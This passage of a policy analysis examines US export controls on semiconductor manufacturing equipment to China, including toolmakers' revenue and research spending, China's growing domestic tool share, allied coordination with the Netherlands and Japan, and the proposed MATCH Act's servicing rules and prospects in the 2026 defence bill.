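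Nobody outside the companies knows *l*. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study of American chip companies by a Washington think tank, also includes a case in which they lose a quarter of their Chinese revenue. In its other cases they lose half, all, or an amount based on the US list of restricted companies. Its model then estimates how lower revenue would reduce research and jobs. That is a reasonable way to show what might be at stake, but it offers little evidence that controls reduce research, because the model assumes they do. To measure *l*, researchers would need records of refused licences and of the bids that American firms lost in China, with the reason for each loss. Reinsch and his co-authors sensibly propose that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers about this.

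The two sides disagree mainly about the value of *m*. Allen argues that controls moved demand more than they destroyed it, because the world still needs advanced chips, and if Chinese fabs can't buy the machines to make them, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will. ASML's finance chief told analysts in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers, and that it doesn't matter to the company which country produces them.

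American toolmakers can recover lost Chinese sales by selling to fabs elsewhere only if the Chinese fab goes without the machine. If the fab buys a Japanese or Chinese machine instead, production stays in China and the American firm recovers nothing. A control that denies the machine therefore costs toolmakers less, in this respect, than one that buyers can get around. Even then, foreign fabs can't serve all of the demand that Chinese fabs would have met, because the United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.

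Applied Materials provides a rough check. If the 28% share applied to all its revenue, its Chinese sales fell by about a fifth between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from roughly $9.8 billion to $7.9 billion. Yet its total revenue rose 4% to a record $28.37 billion (Applied Materials, 2025), so it had more money for research than before. This doesn't show that *m* was high, because most of the new demand came from the AI boom and would probably have arrived without the controls.

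The boom has since grown. Applied Materials' revenue rose 53% to $10.41 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Chipmaking tools are now scarce worldwide. While the shortage lasts, a toolmaker that can't ship a machine to China can often sell it to someone else, and *m* may be close to one for many products. The industry's warning will matter more when demand drops and toolmakers want their Chinese customers back.

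### Research spending went up

Schumacher tested the effect on research more directly. He divided the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares by whether the October 2022 controls had affected them, based on what managers told investors. He compared each group's research spending in the two years before the controls with the two years after. Spending rose by 68% on average at the affected companies and by 27% at the others. After the Huawei restrictions of 2019, it rose by about 30% in both groups.

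These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that controls soon force companies to cut research. They don't show that controls help, and Schumacher doesn't suggest that they do. The 2022 controls targeted technology for AI data centres, so the affected companies were often those with the most to gain from the AI boom. Without controls, their research might have grown faster. He also mentions government subsidies, which arrived at about the same time, and the large profits of the leading firms. The sample includes chip companies as well as toolmakers, and two years is a short period for testing an argument about long-term decline.

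A profitable company can maintain its research spending when revenue falls. Applied Materials had revenue of $34.45 billion in fiscal 2026, with a gross margin of 50%, according to a Korean news report (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). It returned $4.75 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. Losing 9% of its revenue would have reduced sales by about $3.1 billion and, at that margin, gross profit by about $1.6 billion. The company could have covered this by paying shareholders less, without cutting research. A small toolmaker with thin profits and one or two big Chinese customers would have fewer options, and averages for large listed companies would not reflect its situation.

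### How many Chinese tools do Chinese fabs use?

The two 2024 CSIS reports give very different figures for Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market. For 2023, Allen calculated that they supplied 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought, by value, and cited an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. Reinsch and colleagues put the share at 40% for the same year, up from 21% in 2022. They also cited a broker's finding that local firms won 47% of the equipment tenders from Chinese contract chipmakers between January and August 2023.

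Part of the difference probably comes from how the domestic share is counted. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, cites a Chinese analysis firm that puts the share at about 23% of spending on new tools but 35% of the tools installed in fabs. Chinese tools tend to be cheaper, so they make up a larger share of tools than of spending. Among other recent estimates, the market research firm Yole Group gives a figure close to 23% in *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, while van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, reports the 35% figure from China's semiconductor association.

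| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8% | Yole Group |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen |
| 2023 | 40% | Reinsch and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 21% | Huatai Securities, in Caixin Global |
| 2025 | 23.2% | Yole Group |
| 2025 | 35% | China Semiconductor Industry Association, in van Gerven |

Figures from different sources can't be joined into one trend line, but each series that covers more than one year is rising. Huatai's figure rose six percentage points in a year and the association's rose ten. Financial News (2026) reports Deloitte China's estimate that the Chinese market was worth $55.9 billion in 2025, so each percentage point of spending is worth more than half a billion dollars a year. Measured by value, the Chinese share has more than doubled since 2021, and design-out is clearly under way.

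### Did the controls cause it?

China wanted its own chipmaking tools years before the controls. Allen points to a government roadmap from September 2015 that called for Chinese firms to supply 50% of the equipment for older production processes by 2020 and 30% for more advanced ones by 2025. It also called for China to build its own EUV lithography machines by 2030. The current period of chip controls began in April 2018, with American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, without any US export controls on those machines.

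Allen's evidence also partly supports the industry. He accepts that the ZTE case greatly increased China's determination to do without American technology. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. YMTC faced no significant American controls at the time, but acted because it feared them. This is much what Manocha warned about in 2020, so threats of new controls can encourage companies to replace American products even if the government never imposes the controls.

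Controls can also make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to build the better tools they want. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell them parts and expert advice, but later rules cut off much of that help. Allen found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The slowdown could mean that controls held the companies back, but stockpiling of foreign machines could also have temporarily reduced their sales. His figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be among the most important.

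By 2026 Beijing was pushing chipmakers harder to buy Chinese tools. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays reports of an unpublished rule that Chinese chipmakers must buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from local suppliers. American policy may have helped prompt the rule, but lifting the controls probably wouldn't make Beijing withdraw it. Reinsch and his co-authors, who want fewer unilateral controls, also doubt that loosening them would fully reverse the shift to local tools. The global tool shortage now gives Chinese fabs another reason to buy locally.

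Allen goes too far when he compares tool exports to selling China nuclear submarines. He argues that the extra revenue would be a poor reason to sell them, because China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own shipyards. That is true of submarines, but most chipmaking tools are less dangerous. For a machine that makes ordinary car chips, the revenue may well be worth more than the delay a ban would cause.

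### Which tools still give the United States leverage

A national average is a poor measure of leverage, because a fab needs every type of machine on its line. A fab with Chinese equipment for nine steps out of ten still can't produce chips if it has no machine for the tenth. According to Yole Group, Chinese suppliers are quickly replacing foreign ones in etching, deposition and polishing. Chinese inspection tools are advancing more slowly, and lithography remains China's biggest long-term problem. This pattern helps compute governance, since advanced AI chips depend heavily on lithography, but it hurts Applied Materials and Lam, whose main products are in the categories that China is replacing fastest.

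Chinese firms can also work around a missing machine. Reinsch and colleagues describe how older lithography machines can print fine patterns in several passes, which reportedly lets Chinese fabs make 5-nanometre chips without EUV. They note that analysts still expected China to need EUV for the next generation. The extra passes also require more etching and deposition, and Chinese toolmakers increasingly supply the tools for both. Controls on those tools may therefore become much less effective well before controls on lithography do.

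Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that gross margins mostly did not rise with revenue. An American company in that position might have to cut research, but Chinese toolmakers can rely on the state, which is preparing up to 500 billion yuan in new subsidies for chipmaking, according to TrendForce's sources.

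Yole Group expects Chinese toolmakers to have 39% of their home market by 2030. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering or licensing would not be in wide use until after 2030. By then, China's dependence on foreign tools may provide less leverage in bargaining for such mechanisms.

### Could public money make up for lost sales?

If lost revenue did reduce research, governments could fund some of that research. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and that the United States should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. SEMI also wants public research funding.

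The lost research money looks small enough for a government to replace. Suppose a toolmaker earns $30 billion a year and spends an eighth of it, $3.75 billion, on research. A 3% cut to that research would be about $110 million a year, and a 9% cut about $340 million. A government that imposes controls for national security could reasonably treat replacing this money as part of the cost of the controls. But it would need to pay every year, whereas a company with steady customers can plan its research without waiting for Congress. The government would also need evidence of the loss, or it might subsidise research that a company with record sales would have done anyway.

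Money can't replace everything a customer provides. Engineers improve a machine by watching it run in a fab, and a Chinese toolmaker gets that experience with each order it takes from an American competitor. A research grant could help the American company develop its next machine, but the Chinese fab would still be learning to work without the company's tools.

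## Can controls on chipmaking tools work without the allies?

A US ban on a chipmaking tool does little to a Chinese fab that can buy a comparable machine from a Dutch or Japanese company. Manocha based much of his 2021 letter on this point, and supporters of controls, such as Martijn Rasser, also wanted the allies to act together.

The United States can restrict sales of many foreign machines without its allies' consent, because the machines depend on American parts or on chips made with American tools. Congress is close to ordering the government to use that power, through the MATCH Act. The threat may well lead the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on tools, but it would probably make them less willing to help with a later agreement on AI safety.

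### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

Suppose a Chinese fab wants machines that a Dutch company and a Japanese company make equally well, and the order would bring $100 million in profit. If both governments allow the sale, the companies split the order and earn $50 million each. If only one government allows it, that country's company earns the full $100 million. If neither does, the fab can't buy the machines, and each government gets a security benefit it values at *D*.

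Each government will allow the sale if it expects the other to allow it, because a ban would cost its own company $50 million without depriving the fab of anything. If it expects the other to refuse, it will also refuse, but only if *D* is greater than $100 million.

If both governments value denial that highly, they only need confidence in each other, which sharing information about licence decisions might provide. If one of them cares more about the sale than about denial, confidence won't help, and someone has to compensate or threaten that government. The Netherlands may well be in this position, because it is a small country with one very large toolmaker, while the United States sees China as a military rival.

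The problem also differs by machine. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, so the Dutch government can block their export by itself. Etching and deposition tools come from American and Japanese companies and, increasingly, from Chinese ones, so a Chinese fab might still find a local substitute even if all the allies banned those tools.

SEMI's 2021 charts of foreign suppliers are good evidence only against a ban that the allies don't join. If the allies do join, whether the ban works depends on how good Chinese-made tools are.

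### How the allies joined

The most valuable control on chipmaking tools came from quiet diplomacy. In 2019, after the first Trump administration lobbied it, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China without waiting for the allies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of tool that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese fabs use DUV, an older kind of lithography, to make their most advanced chips.

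The September 2024 framework added an incentive for countries to adopt matching controls, because those that did could trade the listed items more freely with the United States. That December, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to some foreign-made tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others.

Acting first probably helped the United States win over its allies. They agreed within about three months of the October 2022 rules, and Washington could show that its own companies were already bearing the cost. Foreign rivals also don't seem to have taken over the American toolmakers' Chinese business, since those companies' Chinese revenue kept growing until 2024. But Chinese fabs had most of a year to buy Japanese and Dutch machines before the new licence rules applied. The Dutch government had also agreed to a strict control on EUV machines before the United States imposed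 broad controls of its own. And Washington was threatening throughout to extend its rules abroad, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement was voluntary.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would put a deadline on this diplomacy. The US government would ask every allied country that makes important chipmaking tools to adopt controls equivalent to its own. If a country had not done so by the deadline, American controls would apply to machines exported from there.

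The bill has changed since its supporters drafted it. The table compares a draft of 27 March, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), with Representative Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the replacement text he offered in April for the House committee's debate.

| | March draft | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
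| Exports to the Chinese plants covered | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of machines in those plants | Denied | Licence required |
| Tools listed by type | All immersion DUV lithography, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and tools for connections that run through a chip | None of these; the text refers to entries in the US control list |
| Chinese companies listed by name | Five chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, and ten toolmakers | None |
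| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both texts would extend controls to foreign machines by widening the foreign direct product rule and the de minimis rule. The usual 25% threshold for controlled American content would fall to zero. The bill would also cover any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. American tools are so common in fabs that this could include nearly every modern machine. If a Japanese company built an etching machine with no American parts and a Taiwanese chip in its control board, it might still need permission from Washington.

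The government could also restrict what foreign toolmakers do with American components. The April text lists DUV light sources, lasers, optics, certain power generators, and the chucks that hold a wafer in place for officials to consider. Commerce would write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the controls and the penalties for breaking them.

The bill covers a required minimum list of tools. It covers any other tool only if officials find that China and the other "countries of concern" don't make a comparable one in high volume. This is a foreign availability test, but it leaves out allied suppliers on the assumption that they will join the controls or be subject to them anyway. The March draft judged availability on the day the Act became law. The April version drops that date and requires a yearly review, so officials could remove a tool from the list when Chinese companies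 catch up. That would be a sensible concession to SEMI's argument, though an American toolmaker might have few Chinese customers to return to by then.

The April text also no longer lists cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes in a very cold wafer and is useful for making flash memory. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron have an interest in that market. Baumgartner's text includes no reason for the change, and officials could still add any of these tools that met the general test.

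The plants covered include those that make advanced chips in China and those of all Chinese toolmakers. The bill covers the toolmakers because they also buy foreign components, and restricting them is meant to slow design-out. It exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, which matters to SEMI members such as Samsung and SK hynix.

### The dispute over servicing

Supporters of the bill argue that gaps between national rules let Chinese fabs obtain what they need. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort in the Senate, says that keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

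The servicing rules are the most likely to have a quick effect. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore do little to them at first. But the machines need regular maintenance, and stockpiled spare parts can't replace the work of ASML's engineers. IO+ reports that without ASML's help, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

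The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, remote software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance. Cutting all of this off would force Chinese fabs to learn to service their own machines, and some would eventually succeed. It would also remove foreign engineers who can see how a fab uses its machines. Manocha's 2021 warning that lost trade means lost information applies well here.

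Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the rules for the version in the annual defence bill. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban. How much this helps depends on how often Washington grants permission, which the April text leaves unclear. It requires a licence for servicing, and later calls for officials to certify that they review applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

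ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML opposes the bill, so it has reason to emphasise the worst case, and the softer servicing rule makes Dassen's figures less likely. But even the JPMorgan estimate is larger than the losses toolmakers have so far reported in their accounts.

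### Objections from Europe

The Dutch government objects mainly to having American law decide what a Dutch company may export. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. The Netherlands prefers to decide on licences case by case and to coordinate voluntarily with other countries. Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in December.

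Other Europeans have made similar complaints. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, according to 葉. A senior European official said that when the EU asked about the bill, the White House called it Congress's own initiative. In that answer the White House took no position on the bill, which leaves the Europeans with no one in the administration to bargain with.

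Dassen also argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. Restrictions do encourage Chinese companies to try, as YMTC's campaign against American products showed. But the argument is weaker for lithography, where they have made the least progress, than for etching and deposition.

A harder objection for Washington is that it has asked ASML to give up sales of older machines to China while letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there. Critics in Europe have noticed this, IO+ reports. Chinese AI developers can use the chips immediately, whereas a lithography machine helps them only after a fab has learned to make good chips with it. The United States would have a stronger case if it also restricted its own most valuable exports.

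China could also punish European companies that comply with American law. Its blocking rules are meant to stop companies from following foreign laws that Beijing considers illegitimate. ASML might therefore have to break either American or Chinese law. Manocha warned of the same danger for American exporters in his 2021 letter, and the MATCH Act would extend it to their foreign competitors.

### SEMI's members on both sides

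The MATCH Act would give American toolmakers much of what SEMI has requested, because their Dutch and Japanese competitors would face the same limits. Under the April text, nothing in the Act directs officials to hold American companies to controls that allies don't match in practice. The text also forbids extending the deadline if that would put American companies at a disadvantage to allied ones.

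But the bill would do this through the foreign direct product rule, whose expansion SEMI opposed in 2020. ASML and Tokyo Electron, also SEMI members, would lose sales because of a law their own governments had not passed. The controls might cover every supplier country, as SEMI wants, but they would not be narrow or freely chosen by the allies.

SEMI could fairly easily support parts of the bill, such as the availability test, the yearly review and the channel for companies to give officials confidential information. The deadline would be harder to support because SEMI's members would probably disagree about the threat attached to it. American members might accept the threat in return for equal treatment, while Dutch and Japanese members would probably want SEMI to oppose it.

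The bill also changes foreign toolmakers' incentive to replace American parts. Under the usual 25% threshold, a Dutch toolmaker could escape US control by reducing its American content from 30% to 20%. Under the bill's threshold of zero, it would have to remove every controlled American part and also find chips made without American technology, which is close to impossible today. So the bill gives foreign toolmakers little reason to replace a few parts now, but a strong reason to look for a complete alternative over the next decade.

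### The chip bills in the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027 and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Plans to include chip controls were public by July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

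The bills gained support in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The allegations concern AI chips and have no obvious bearing on whether controls on Dutch lithography machines would work.

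On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the final package: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act, and the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips go. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which BIS began to address in its November rule. Faisal reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, so the ban would cost it less now than a year ago. The ban would still answer part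 of the European complaint, because the United States would be giving up valuable exports of its own.

Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and Trump has to sign it. The White House often presses for last changes while the two chambers reconcile their versions, but the chip bills came through that stage with only minor ones, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that he expects Trump to sign because Trump wants the military spending. In the same Marketplace report, the head of an AI safety advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. With Scott's agreement, the odds are probably better than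 that.

Press reports in early December still describe a 150-day deadline for the allies. If Trump signed the bill at the end of the month, the Netherlands and Japan would have until about the end of May 2027 to change their export rules or persuade Washington that their existing controls have the same practical effect.

### Forced partners and a safety agreement

An international agreement on AI safety would need the same allies, but for a different purpose. If countries agreed to allow only AI chips with built-in metering, for example, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to continually prevent their own companies from supplying advanced tools to fabs that made chips without it.

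A government that adopts a control under threat has less reason to look for companies evading it than one that believes in the control. The MATCH Act addresses this by requiring the United States to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally has materially weakened its rules. But Washington would first have to discover the problem, and would depend partly on the ally's customs and licensing officials for the evidence.

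Forced controls could still help bring about a safety agreement if they kept China dependent on foreign tools for longer, because China would then have more to gain from a deal that restored its access. The MATCH Act lets officials lift the extended controls when an ally adopts its own, but neither text provides for easing them if China accepts inspections of its data centres. Congress would have to add that option, or pass another law when a deal was close.

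The timing is also poor. If the Act became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering or licensing would not be in wide use until mid-2032 at the earliest, even if companies started work on them now. After the Act expired, Washington would need either a new law or allies that had come to want the controls themselves.
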